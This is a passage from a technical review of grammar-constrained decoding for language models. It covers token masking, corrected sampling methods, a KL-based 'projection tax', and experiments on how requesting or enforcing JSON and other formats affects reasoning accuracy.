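where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ when the current output is $y$. The total probability of all valid outputs cancels out of this ratio, so the software never has to calculate it. In the invented example, if each proposal starts from scratch, the software always accepts a move from the wrong answer to the correct one and accepts the reverse move only one time in nine. That exactly offsets the mask's preference for the wrong answer. The chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 18% after one proposal and to about 46% after ten, but every proposal costs another generation.

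Another approach is to generate several outputs under the mask and correct their weights. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) compares plain masking with versions that weight each sample and versions that also resample during generation. Resampling drops partial outputs with low weights and copies those with high ones. The correction for masking is the product of the $Z_t$ values along the path. In a typical batch of ten from the invented example, nine wrong answers have a weight of 0.1 each and one correct answer has a weight of 0.9. The wrong answers also total 0.9, so a draw from the weighted batch is correct half the time.

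But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten samples begins with `b`, and reweighting can't recover an answer that wasn't sampled. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) therefore aims to improve the distribution the samples come from.

Other work tries to reduce the computation required. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) checks far fewer tokens against the constraint at each step and calculates weights that correct the result. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps the exactness of rejection sampling but avoids openings that proved invalid in earlier samples.

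*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to suit the grammar. Across three structured-generation tasks and three model sizes, training improved masked greedy decoding by 9.8 points on average. On two of the tasks, the trained model matched or beat sampling methods that generated ten times as much text. But training changes the model's distribution, so this approach no longer aims to reproduce what the original model would have written.

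There is little evidence that these methods help with reasoning problems. Park and colleagues tested them on program synthesis and parsing. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues mainly wanted to generate varied inputs to find software bugs, and matching a distribution matters more for that than for answering a single arithmetic problem correctly.

### The "projection tax"

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* that the amount of distortion depends on how much probability the model gives to valid tokens. They call this probability the feasible mass, which is the same as $Z_t$.

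They measure distortion with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Masking multiplies the probability of every allowed token by the same factor, $1/Z_t$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the tokens the masked model can draw, so for one step it is simply

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_C \,\|\, P) = \log\frac{1}{Z_t}.$$

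If the allowed tokens had 60% of the probability, as in the earlier masking example, the distortion is 0.51 (using natural logarithms). If they had 1%, it is 4.6. Over a whole output the distortions add up:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_C(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_C}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{1}{Z_t}\right].$$

Reddy and colleagues call this total the projection tax, after the geometric operation. Projecting a point perpendicularly onto a flat surface gives the nearest point on that surface. Similarly, the masked distribution is the closest to the original in KL divergence among all distributions that use only allowed tokens.

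Masking makes the smallest possible change to the model's distribution at each step, but not over the whole output. In the invented example, the first step adds no divergence from the model's original distribution. The second adds 2.30 after `a` and 0.11 after `b`, so the average divergence is 2.08. True conditioning has a divergence of only $\log(1/0.18) = 1.71$, the minimum for any method that guarantees valid output. The remaining 0.37 is the extra distortion from masking one step at a time. Park and colleagues use the same decomposition to measure how far a sampler is from the conditioned distribution.

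So a large projection tax doesn't necessarily mean that masking has favoured the wrong answer. Suppose every valid output must start with an opening brace, and the model gives that brace a probability of 0.001. That one token adds 6.9 to the tax. But masking divides the probability of every valid output by the same 0.001, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Masking distorts the choice between valid answers only when their paths differ in feasible mass.

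Reddy and colleagues describe a second way low feasible mass could do harm. If the model is forced to write a brace or field name that it would rarely have written itself, it may then predict the answer less well. True conditioning would not solve this problem, because a conditioned output has to begin with the same brace.

Their example is the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81, with an output that has a single `answer` field. Under masking, the model answered 27. When it first wrote an unconstrained draft and then filled in the field, it gave the correct answer, 14. The draft made the JSON tokens much more probable, as their theory predicts. But it also let the model work through the equation before answering, and 27 is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step. We therefore can't use this example to separate the effect of low feasible mass from the effect of answering without a chain of thought.

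They also use Pinsker's inequality to prove that strict accuracy under the mask can differ from unconstrained strict accuracy by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the tax. When the tax is small, masking can't change strict accuracy much. Once the tax exceeds 2, the limit is above 100 percentage points and no longer rules anything out. A single forced token with a probability below 0.135 is enough to push the tax past 2. In the invented example the tax is 2.08, yet strict accuracy rises by only one point.

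### A theorem that masking cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues start from the same formula and reach a more reassuring result. They prove that constrained decoding cannot lower expected accuracy, under four assumptions:

- The prompt is the same with and without the mask.
- The reasoning $R$ is fixed, and the software masks only the answer that comes after it.
- The constraint allows the correct answer.
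- An answer that the parser cannot extract counts as wrong, even if it is correct.

Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer in its accepted form, and let $Z_t^*$ be the feasible mass at each step on the way to it. Expected accuracy is then just the probability of writing $Y^*$, and

$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_t Z_t^*} \ \ge\ P(Y^* \mid x, R),$$

because each $Z_t^*$ is greater than 0 and at most 1. If the mask blocks any token with positive probability on the path to $Y^*$, accuracy strictly increases. A tighter constraint that still allows $Y^*$, such as one that fixes the number of letters in the answer, can block more wrong tokens and so increase it further. The result also holds for greedy decoding. If the model's most probable token is always a valid one, the mask leaves the output unchanged, as Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, note.

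The proof is simple and correct, but it depends heavily on the fourth assumption. In the Eliza example, the mask raised strict accuracy from 0.45 to 0.75 by blocking a dollar sign and a quotation mark. If the model would have gone on to write `$460` or `"460"` after those tokens, a lenient scorer would have accepted both. Lenient accuracy would then have been 0.85 without the mask, and the mask would have lowered it by 10 points.

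The theorem is compatible with the distortion that Park and colleagues describe. In the example with `a` and `b`, if everything the model writes counts as the answer, masking raises the probability of the valid correct answer from 0.09 to 0.10, as the theorem requires, but it also raises the probability of the valid wrong answer from 0.09 to 0.90. Masking's 0.10 is higher than the 0.09 for unconstrained output under strict scoring, which is the comparison in the theorem. Park and colleagues instead compare it with the 0.50 that true conditioning would give. Someone who cares only whether the model can solve the problem would compare it with the lenient score of 0.91.

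The second assumption excludes reasoning written inside the constrained format. If a JSON answer has a `reasoning` field, the mask is already active while the model reasons. It forces the opening brace and field name and blocks characters that are illegal in a JSON string, such as a raw line break. The model may then write different reasoning than it would without the mask, so $R$ is no longer fixed.

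Suppose that `a` and `b` are the first tokens of the reasoning and that the scorer checks only the final answer, so it can now read all four outputs in the table. The mask then lowers accuracy from 0.91 to 0.10, even though the prompt is the same and a valid, correct output exists.

Nguyen and colleagues show that a constraint reduces accuracy to zero if it removes all the good reasoning and gives perfect accuracy if it allows only good reasoning. In practice, a constraint removes some good and some bad reasoning, and they describe the effect on accuracy as indeterminate.

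A weaker guarantee still holds for a whole output, including the reasoning. According to the formula that Reddy and colleagues also derive, masking never makes a valid output less probable. So accuracy can't fall under strict scoring, which gives credit only when the whole output satisfies the constraint. It can fall when the scorer accepts outputs that the mask would have blocked.

Reddy and colleagues' results for a 14-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 show how much the scoring can matter. Under strict scoring, the model got 47.0% right with a prompt asking for JSON and 47.6% with the mask added. When they scored only the correctness of the answer, accuracy with the JSON prompt was 70.8%, and adding the mask lowered it to 47.6%. If both comparisons used the same prompt, strict scoring rejected many of the model's correct answers without the mask because of their form.

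Their strict scores on GSM8K don't fit the guarantee, however. The same model scored 91.13% with the JSON prompt but 86.43% with the mask. If the mask had been the only difference, expected strict accuracy could not have fallen. Some other condition probably differed too, such as the prompt, the length limit or how closely the parser's rules matched the grammar.

### What a model cannot compute without room to reason

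Even a perfect sampler can't help if the format leaves the model no room to work out the answer. Banerjee and colleagues prove a result of this kind using circuit complexity, which classifies problems by the circuits needed to solve them.

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that takes in zeros and ones. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the total with a fixed number. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a constant depth, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. (The proof also requires that a simple procedure can build the circuit for each input length.) Because their depth is constant, these circuits can do many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence.

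A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, has a similar limit. It produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a constant-depth threshold circuit can simulate the computation of one token, if the precision of the model's numbers grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

Suppose the grammar allows only a finite set of answers, the longest of which has a fixed length of $N$ tokens. If a circuit of depth $C$ can simulate generating one token, then stacking $N$ copies gives a circuit of depth $N \times C$, which is still constant. Applying the mask adds only a fixed amount of work per step. So the model can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ under that grammar.

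One problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ is st-connectivity, which means deciding whether a traveller can get from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. The answer is yes or no, but finding it may require following a route that can get longer as the map grows. St-connectivity is among the hardest problems in the class NL, so a TC⁰ solution would make the two classes equal. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it.

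A chain of thought removes the limit because its length can grow with the problem. The model can write down the places it has reached so far and use that list to find the next ones. Banerjee and colleagues build on another result, which shows that for every Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) there is a transformer that can simulate it by writing one token per step. They prove that this remains possible under constrained decoding if the grammar allows reasoning before the answer. Their algorithm, also called CRANE, leaves the reasoning unconstrained and masks tokens only inside marked expressions.

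The limit comes from the missing reasoning, and the mask matters only because it forces the short answer. A model that replies in free text with a single word faces the same limit. A model that puts its answer before its reasoning also faces it, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did on the Last Letter task.

Banerjee and colleagues' own experiments fit this reading. They tested nine models on GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K in which the answer is a formula. When the models answered without a chain of thought, masking changed accuracy by no more than two points for eight of them and raised it by five points for the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B.

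The theorem explains less about how ordinary models lose accuracy in JSON. It concerns a fixed model as its inputs get longer, so it doesn't predict failure on any particular problem of ordinary size. A model with dozens of layers might solve every street map that fits on a page. The theorem also doesn't show that the arithmetic in GSM8K lies outside TC⁰. When a model gets a GSM8K problem wrong without a chain of thought, the more likely explanation is that it never learned to do all the steps at once.

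Banerjee and colleagues also acknowledge that their proof covers only finite sets of answers. A JSON object with an open `reasoning` field before the answer can be arbitrarily long, so the proof does not apply to it. Strictly, it doesn't apply to the formulas in GSM-Symbolic either, because their grammar sets no limit on a formula's length. It also doesn't apply to a model that finishes thinking before the mask starts.

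## How much of the loss comes from the request, and how much from blocking tokens?

When software enforces JSON, two things usually change at once. The prompt asks for the format, and the decoder blocks any token that would break it. Kurt's experiment varied only the blocking, and Yuan and colleagues varied only the request. Lee and colleagues reported an experiment in April 2026 that varied both, and they found that most of the accuracy loss occurred with the request alone, before any tokens were blocked.

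### One prompt, with and without the mask

They tested ten models. Six have published weights and between 3 and 32 billion parameters. These are two sizes each of Qwen3 and Olmo 3, plus SmolLM3-3B and Nemotron 3 Nano. The other four (GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) are available only through their developers' services. Each model answered questions from MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic in free text, JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Every format had a place for reasoning, followed by a place for the answer.

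Prompts that requested a format included its grammar, two worked examples, or both. The researchers ran each version with and without constrained decoding. They left out constrained decoding with no mention of the format in the prompt, because it produced incoherent text.

Their main comparison uses the prompt with both the grammar and the examples, and runs it with and without the mask. Only the mask changes between the two runs, so any difference beyond random variation must come from the mask, and the rest of the gap with free text comes from the request. Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, for instance, scored 84.0% in free text, 72.5% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 67.3% when the software also enforced it. The request lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, and the mask lowered it by another 5.2.

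Lee and colleagues scored leniently so that masking tokens would not raise scores just by making answers readable. On MATH-500, a rule-based scorer kept missing correct answers inside format markup. Replacing it with a language model that judged mathematical equivalence cut the average loss on that benchmark from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from the scoring.

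### How the loss divides

The six open models gave 72 combinations of model, task and format. The researchers compared each combination with free text both with and without the mask, for a total of 144 comparisons. Accuracy changed significantly in 76 of them and fell in 72 of those. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results. Of the losses, 40 were on MATH-500 and 26 on ZebraLogic. Only six were on GPQA, but a loss of a few points is hard to detect with its 198 questions.

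A second analysis tested the request and the mask separately. At least one of them had a significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations. The request had a significant effect in 36 and the mask in 15, but the mask's effect was the only significant one in just three.

Those counts understate the mask's effect, because a small effect rarely reaches significance on a few hundred questions. The average losses are a better guide. Lee and colleagues report an average loss of 3.9 points from the request and a further 1.6 from the mask, so the mask accounts for about 30% of the total, which isn't negligible. (Averaging their full results for the same prompt gives 4.7 and 1.6 points, and a share of 26%.) The mask's effect was largest on MATH-500, where the full results give an average loss of 5.9 points from the request and another 3.0 from the mask. On each of the other two benchmarks, the mask added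 about one point.

The next table averages over the six open models, three benchmarks and three prompt versions. Free-form accuracy, averaged the same way, was 61.5%.

| Format | Valid when requested (%) | Valid when enforced (%) | Accuracy when requested (%) | Accuracy when enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 65.0 | 96.2 | 56.4 | 54.3 |
| XML | 60.7 | 97.0 | 57.4 | 54.5 |
| Markdown | 46.5 | 94.3 | 58.6 | 57.1 |
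| LaTeX | 50.5 | 81.4 | 56.8 | 57.0 |
| All | 55.7 | 92.2 | 57.3 | 55.7 |

Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy. Lee and colleagues describe accuracy as unchanged, though it fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, the same 1.6-point drop that they attribute to masking elsewhere. *STAGE* (2026), a paper on extracting JSON records from documents, reports a similar result on a task with much less reasoning. A schema mask made an untrained Qwen3-4B's outputs valid more often, but it did not make the field values more accurate.

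The mask lowered accuracy most in XML and not at all in LaTeX, possibly because the grammars forbid different things inside the reasoning. The XML grammar for MATH-500 bars the characters `<` and `>` from the reasoning text, so a model working on an inequality can't write "x > 3". The Markdown grammar bars lines in the reasoning from starting with two or more hash signs. If a model types `##` to open a subheading for its next step, the only valid continuation is `## Answer`, which ends the reasoning early (the previous section describes this kind of trap).

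The MATH-500 results fit this explanation. With the full prompt, the mask raised the average loss from 6.2 to 11.1 points in XML and from 2.9 to 6.5 in Markdown, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 in LaTeX. Nobody has tested the individual rules, though. Allowing inequality signs in the grammar would be an easy first test.

If masking lowers accuracy so little on average, better sampling methods can recover little. Lee and colleagues draw this conclusion about grammar-aligned decoding, although they did not test any such methods. An exact sampler could improve accuracy by more than masking lowers it if the invalid outputs were mostly wrong. But Lee and colleagues also report that models that followed the format lost about as much accuracy as models that did not, so there is little reason to expect a large gain.

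### Why would a mere request cost anything?

More guidance in the prompt did not eliminate the loss, although weak prompts had explained much of the loss in the 2024 experiments. Without the mask, the open models lost an average of 4.1 points when the prompt contained only the grammar, 3.9 with only the examples, and 4.7 with both. Every format-requesting prompt contained at least one of the two, so the experiment didn't measure how much worse a bare request would have been. The free-form prompt contained no examples, but that difference doesn't explain the loss, which was about the same when the format-requesting prompt had no examples either.

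Answer length is a better clue. In roughly 110,000 pairs of free-form and formatted answers to the same question, the formatted answer was shorter 71% of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Lee and colleagues found that a model that got a question right in free text was least likely to get it wrong in the format when the two answers were about equally long. It got the question wrong more than 40% of the time when the format had shortened or lengthened the answer most. So a model with an open `reasoning` field may write less in it, as GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have done in the first experiments.

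The pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask. Overall, 24.1% of correct free-form answers became wrong with the request alone, and 25.9% with both the request and the mask. Some of those changes would occur between any two runs, since the models sampled at a temperature of 1.0. The link with length is only a correlation, because the experiment did not hold length fixed. Hard questions may make both the length and the answer less stable.

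### A model that the mask did break

The average hides a severe failure in GPT-5.4-nano. On MATH-500, the model scored 88.9% in free text and lost only 2.7 points when the prompt asked for XML. When the software enforced the XML grammar, the model lost 59 points. It had stopped doing the calculations. Its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It lost 29 points with enforced LaTeX and none with enforced JSON.

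The grammar alone can't be responsible, because the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar, while GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained the newer model to write enforced JSON and that this training did not carry over to other grammars. How the request was sent may also have mattered. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes custom grammars as a feature of tools, to which the model sends text. Lee and colleagues say only that they used the providers' own structured-output services. If they used the tool feature for XML, the model may have treated the text as input for a tool rather than as an answer.

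### Three kinds of constraint

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a set of experiments on eleven open models, alongside their theorem that masking cannot lower accuracy under strict scoring. Ten of the models solved problems. The eleventh, Qwen3-32B, only rewrote other models' answers in two-pass generation. The researchers separate three kinds of constraint that earlier work had tended to lump together:

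- A format constraint enforces the layout and nothing else. The `answer` field may hold any string.
- A validity constraint also limits the answer to values that the task makes possible, such as a non-negative integer for GSM8K or exactly four letters for Last Letter.
- A reasoning constraint controls the reasoning itself. In their tests, it forced the model to begin with "Let's think step by step".

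The table gives results for five of the models on Last Letter, using a mode switch. The prompt is the same across each row.

| Model | No mask (%) | Format constraint (%) | Format and validity constraints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

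Across all ten models, the format constraint added an average of 1.6 points, and the validity constraint added another 8.3. Nearly all of the gain from the format constraint came from Qwen3.5-2B, which left about a third of its answers unreadable on two other tasks. The largest gain from the validity constraint was Llama3-8B's, at 17.4 percentage points (the paper writes this as 17.4%).

The format constraint never lowered accuracy, either here or when the model reasoned inside JSON, whether the task used the usual four names or a harder eight. That makes 40 comparisons without a loss, but Nguyen and colleagues used greedy decoding and strict scoring on these tasks, which guaranteed this result for the reasons given in the previous section. This experiment could not have detected the kind of loss from blocking tokens that Lee and colleagues measured with lenient scoring.

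Strict scoring also inflates some of the gains. When the prompt asked for JSON on GSM8K, Gemma2-9B produced readable output on 0.2% of the questions and scored zero. With the format and validity constraints on, it scored 86.7%. Nguyen and colleagues describe two common failures without masking, in which the model wraps correct JSON in a code block or writes a full solution in prose before the JSON. They defend counting both as wrong because neither fits the schema, and advise developers who would accept a code block to write a schema that allows one.

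The better evidence that asking for JSON itself lowers accuracy comes from models whose JSON was readable without blocking tokens. On the eight-name task, every JSON output from Qwen3-4B was readable, and the model scored 15.3%. It scored 22.4% when the prompt told it to reason in prose first and then write the answer as JSON. Neither condition blocked tokens, so blocking can't explain the gap. This result comes from only one model on one task, however, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better with its reasoning inside JSON on the four-name version.

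### What the decoder knows about the answer

Validity constraints do improve accuracy, but the gains don't show that masking helps a model reason. The constraint on Last Letter limits the answer to exactly four letters. This length isn't in the free-form prompt, so without the constraint a model has to work it out by counting the names.

For the words "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", the model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but gave its final answer as "oya". The validity constraint forced it to write a fourth letter, which gave the correct answer, "oyaa". In another case, the model wrote "H E N E" and the constraint changed this to "hene". A scorer that ignored spaces would have accepted the original, so that gain comes from tidier output. The "oya" correction changes a wrong answer into a right one, but it relies on the number of letters, which the free-form condition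 didn't include. A fairer comparison would state that number in both prompts.

More informative constraints also bring larger gains on other tasks. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compares three set-ups on 100 requests for JSON that fits a given schema. Masking tokens with the schema's own grammar worked better than masking them with a general JSON grammar, which worked better than no mask.

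A constraint can also reduce accuracy by blocking the words the model was told to use. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the output to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, since the models already complied. The researchers then kept the prompt but blocked both words, allowing only substitutes such as "Good" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

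Reasoning constraints had mixed effects. Forcing the step-by-step opening changed GSM8K scores by −0.3 to +2.5 points. On problems from AIME 2026, a hard mathematics competition, three models gained 1.1 to 2.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%.

### Experiments that point to the decoder

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues. Verma ran three open models on 200 GSM8K questions with five random seeds.

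| Model | Free-form answer (%) | JSON requested (%) | JSON enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

The request helped two models and cost the third 3.4 points. The mask lowered accuracy for all three, by 25.3 points in Llama's case. (Verma warns that the enforced result for gpt-oss-20b is noisy.)

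Yuan and colleagues had found almost the same total loss for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, but in their experiment the request alone caused it. The results may differ because a model that receives only a request can solve the problem in prose and add the JSON afterwards, as Nguyen and colleagues observed. A mask that starts at the first token prevents this. If Llama often did this in Verma's unmasked runs, the loss from moving the reasoning into JSON would appear mostly in the masked runs and be attributed to the mask. This is a guess, because Verma's chapter gives neither the prompt nor the schema. If the schema had no reasoning field, the mask would have removed the chain of thought altogether.

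Results for very small models support this explanation. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with under 2 billion parameters on simple synthetic problems, using a schema that had room only for the answer. Enforcing the schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered lenient accuracy, which counts correct answers in any format, from 19.7% to 11.0%. On two-step arithmetic, when the prompt only asked for JSON, the models answered correctly 32.2% of the time, but only 3.3% of their outputs were both correct and valid. The mask would have blocked nearly all of their correct answers as written. With the mask on, 5.3% of outputs were correct, so strict accuracy rose by two points while lenient accuracy fell by 27. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, was more accurate overall with the mask because it did so badly without it.

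Ray considers another test the clearest evidence that blocking tokens lowers accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a request for a meeting into a calendar entry. It got 91.5% right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when the software enforced the schema, though every output was valid in both conditions. Nearly all the errors under the schema were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

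Masking alone should not lower accuracy when outputs are already valid, because a mask that allows everything the validator accepts would block nothing in them. Something else must have differed. Perhaps the prompt or the software changed, or the mask imposed a field order or spacing that the validator did not require. Whatever the cause, a developer who turns on schema enforcement would still lose the accuracy.

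Enforcement can also help one model and hurt another on the same task. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) tests whether models can write records such as orders and invoices. When the software enforced the structure, Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0% on its first attempt, while a much weaker model rose from 0% to 75%. These tasks need little reasoning, so the results are better evidence of how models respond to enforcement than of the effect of losing the chain of thought.

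### What the two main studies leave open

Lee et al. and Nguyen et al. agree that asking for JSON causes most of the gap between free text and JSON for open models of up to 32 billion parameters and small schemas with a reasoning field. Most of the evidence for this comes from the lenient scores.

Neither study tested large or deeply nested schemas, where a mask has many more chances to block a token the model would otherwise write. Neither used the corrected sampling methods from the previous section, so it is unknown whether those would recover the 1.6 points that Lee and colleagues attribute to masking. They also did not separate out the unmasked outputs in which the model reasoned in prose before writing its JSON, so part of the loss attributed to masking may come from making the model comply with the request.

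## Does the loss disappear when the model reasons freely first?

The loss mostly disappears on mathematics, science and logic problems. In the largest test, models that finished reasoning before starting on the format scored about as well as they did in free text. Some loss can remain, often because converting the reasoning into JSON spoils a correct answer. The loss is harder to remove on writing tasks, because the answer itself is a long text in the required format.

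### The methods on one problem

Eliza's wages ($10 an hour for 40 hours, then $12 an hour for 5) show how the methods differ. The simplest method is to put a `reasoning` field before the `answer` field. The model writes "40 × 10 = 400" and the later steps inside a JSON string, closes the string and writes 460. If the software enforces the schema, the mask applies to the whole output, including the reasoning. This takes one call and adds only punctuation and field names, but it isn't enough to prevent the loss. Every format Lee and colleagues tested had a place for reasoning before the answer, and their open models still lost accuracy.

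In two-pass generation, the first call produces a paragraph ending "Her earnings are $460", and the second call converts that paragraph into JSON. Any mask applies only to the second output. In the second call, the model has to read the first answer and, if the schema has a reasoning field, repeat the reasoning steps.

A model with a thinking phase needs only one call. It works out 460 in its thinking and then writes the JSON, and any masking starts when the thinking ends. The model sees the format request before it starts thinking, whereas the first call in two-pass generation leaves that request out. The thinking uses additional tokens, and in Lee and colleagues' tests it sometimes reached the limit of 8,192.

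Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, propose a mode switch called In-Writing. (This paper came out months before *Constrained Decoding*, the one with the theorem on masking, which has the same lead authors.) The software draws tokens freely and checks each one against a short list of triggers. When a trigger appears, the software discards it and masks every later token until the JSON is complete. The best trigger turned out to be the token that marks the end of the model's text. So when the model has written "Her earnings are $460" and is about to stop, the software makes it carry on:

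```
... 5 × 12 = 60. Her earnings are $460. {"final_answer": 460}
```

The mask covers only the JSON object, which adds 5 to 20 tokens. In the notation used earlier, the answer's probability becomes

$$P_C(Y \mid x) = \sum_R P_C(Y \mid x, R)\,P(R \mid x).$$

When the model reasons freely first, the constraint $C$ applies only to the answer $Y$, so the mask doesn't affect the reasoning $R$. The format request can still affect $R$ if it appears in the prompt $x$, but in most of Nguyen and colleagues' tests the prompt didn't mention the format.

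CRANE, from Banerjee and colleagues, switches back and forth. The model writes freely until it produces an opening delimiter such as `<<`. The software then enforces a grammar for formulas until the closing delimiter, and after that the model is free again:

```
Regular pay is <<40 * 10>> and overtime pay is <<5 * 12>>.
The final answer is <<40 * 10 + 5 * 12>>.
```

The mask therefore applies to the final formula and to any intermediate formula that the model puts between delimiters. Instructions and worked examples in the prompt encourage the model to use the delimiters, but nothing forces it to.

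Draft-conditioned constrained decoding, from Reddy and colleagues, is a form of two-pass generation in which the second pass is always masked. A model first writes a free draft. Then the same model or a smaller one receives the question and the draft and writes JSON under the mask. The software can also sample several drafts, convert each one, and keep the version whose tokens needed the least correction from the mask.

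| Method | Tokens under the mask | Calls | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning field first | Whole output, if the schema is enforced | 1 | Punctuation and field names |
| Two passes | None, or the second output | 2 | Roughly double the tokens |
| Thinking phase | None, or the visible answer | 1 | The thinking |
| Mode switch | The JSON after the trigger | 1 | 5–20 tokens |
| CRANE | Text between delimiters | 1 | 1–24 tokens on average, depending on the model |
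| Draft, then mask | Whole second output | 2 | 13–46% more time than masking in one pass |

The last row comes from runs of four models on MATH-500, where masking took most of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model answered all 500 questions in about 9 seconds without a mask, 94 seconds with one, and 107 seconds with a draft and then a mask.

### What two passes and thinking recovered

Lee and colleagues tested two-pass generation and thinking on the same six open models, three benchmarks and four formats, comparing each method with ordinary formatted answers in 72 cases. Two-pass generation significantly improved accuracy in 42 cases and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Thinking improved accuracy in 43 cases and worsened it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

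The 9.2 points overstate how much of the format loss thinking removes, because thinking also helps models that answer in free text. On MATH-500, thinking first raised SmolLM3-3B's score from 50.8% to 86.4% when the prompt asked for JSON, and from 67.4% to 89.0% in free text. The format loss fell from 16.6 points to 2.6, so about 14 of the 36 points gained with JSON came from removing that loss and the rest from better reasoning in general.

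A fairer measure compares formatted answers with free-text answers under the same thinking setting. This table averages those differences over the six models, all four formats and all versions of the prompt, with and without the mask. (The paper rounds each model's result to a whole point, so the decimals are approximate.)

| Benchmark | One pass | Two passes | One pass with thinking | Two passes with thinking |
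|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | −3.8 | +2.8 | +2.0 | +10.0 |
| MATH-500 | −7.2 | +1.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| ZebraLogic | −4.0 | +1.8 | +1.2 | +10.3 |

By this measure, either method removes the average loss. The best evidence comes from MATH-500, where the original loss was largest and a language model judged the answers.

Rewriting a finished answer as JSON shouldn't make it more accurate, so the gains of about 10 points in the last column need another explanation. They appear only on the two multiple-choice benchmarks, where the researchers extracted the answer by rule. Some free-text outputs probably contained no readable choice, for example because the model reached the token limit while still thinking. The second call sees the task again, so it can work out an answer or guess, and a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Guessing would rarely help on MATH-500, which has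 open-ended answers. If this is right, the free-text scores on GPQA and ZebraLogic are too low, particularly with thinking on, and the true loss from formatting there is somewhat larger than the table suggests.

Thinking first can protect a model's reasoning from the format constraint only if the software starts enforcing the schema after the thinking ends. Lee and colleagues set up their open models that way. Their reasoning tests on hosted models ran with thinking off, so the results don't show when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google start enforcing the schema. A developer could check the effect by turning thinking on, running the same questions with and without the schema, and scoring both sets of answers leniently.

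### How much of a mode switch's gain is reasoning?

Nguyen and colleagues compared their mode switch with three alternatives, using the prompts from Tam and colleagues' 2024 experiments and no worked examples. The first searches the free text for a fixed phrase such as "answer is:". The second has another model extract the answer. The third puts the reasoning in a JSON field.

| Task and model | Free text, fixed phrase (%) | Free text, second model (%) | Mode switch (%) | Reasoning field (%) |
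|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, LLaMA-3-8B | 66.2 | 74.7 | 77.9 | 48.9 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B | 82.7 | 86.5 | 86.9 | 84.2 |
| Last Letter, LLaMA-3-8B | 41.9 | 70.1 | 70.3 | 28.0 |
| Last Letter, Gemma-2-9B | 9.3 | 56.8 | 58.4 | 39.0 |
| Shuffled Objects, LLaMA-3-8B | 1.0 | 27.0 | 39.2 | 15.7 |
| Shuffled Objects, Gemma-2-9B | 10.0 | 49.4 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

According to the paper, the first three methods work from identical reasoning, because the prompt is the same and the model always picks its most probable token. The differences between those columns therefore come from how the answer is read, as with LLaMA's 1% on Shuffled Objects. In one recorded answer, the model made mistakes tracking a series of partner swaps but still ended with the right name, "Helga!", where the scorer required the letter A. When the mode switch made the model add a letter, it added the right one.

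A second model did worse at this, with 27.0% against 39.2%. It read only the first model's text and some instructions, so it may not have known that Helga was option A.

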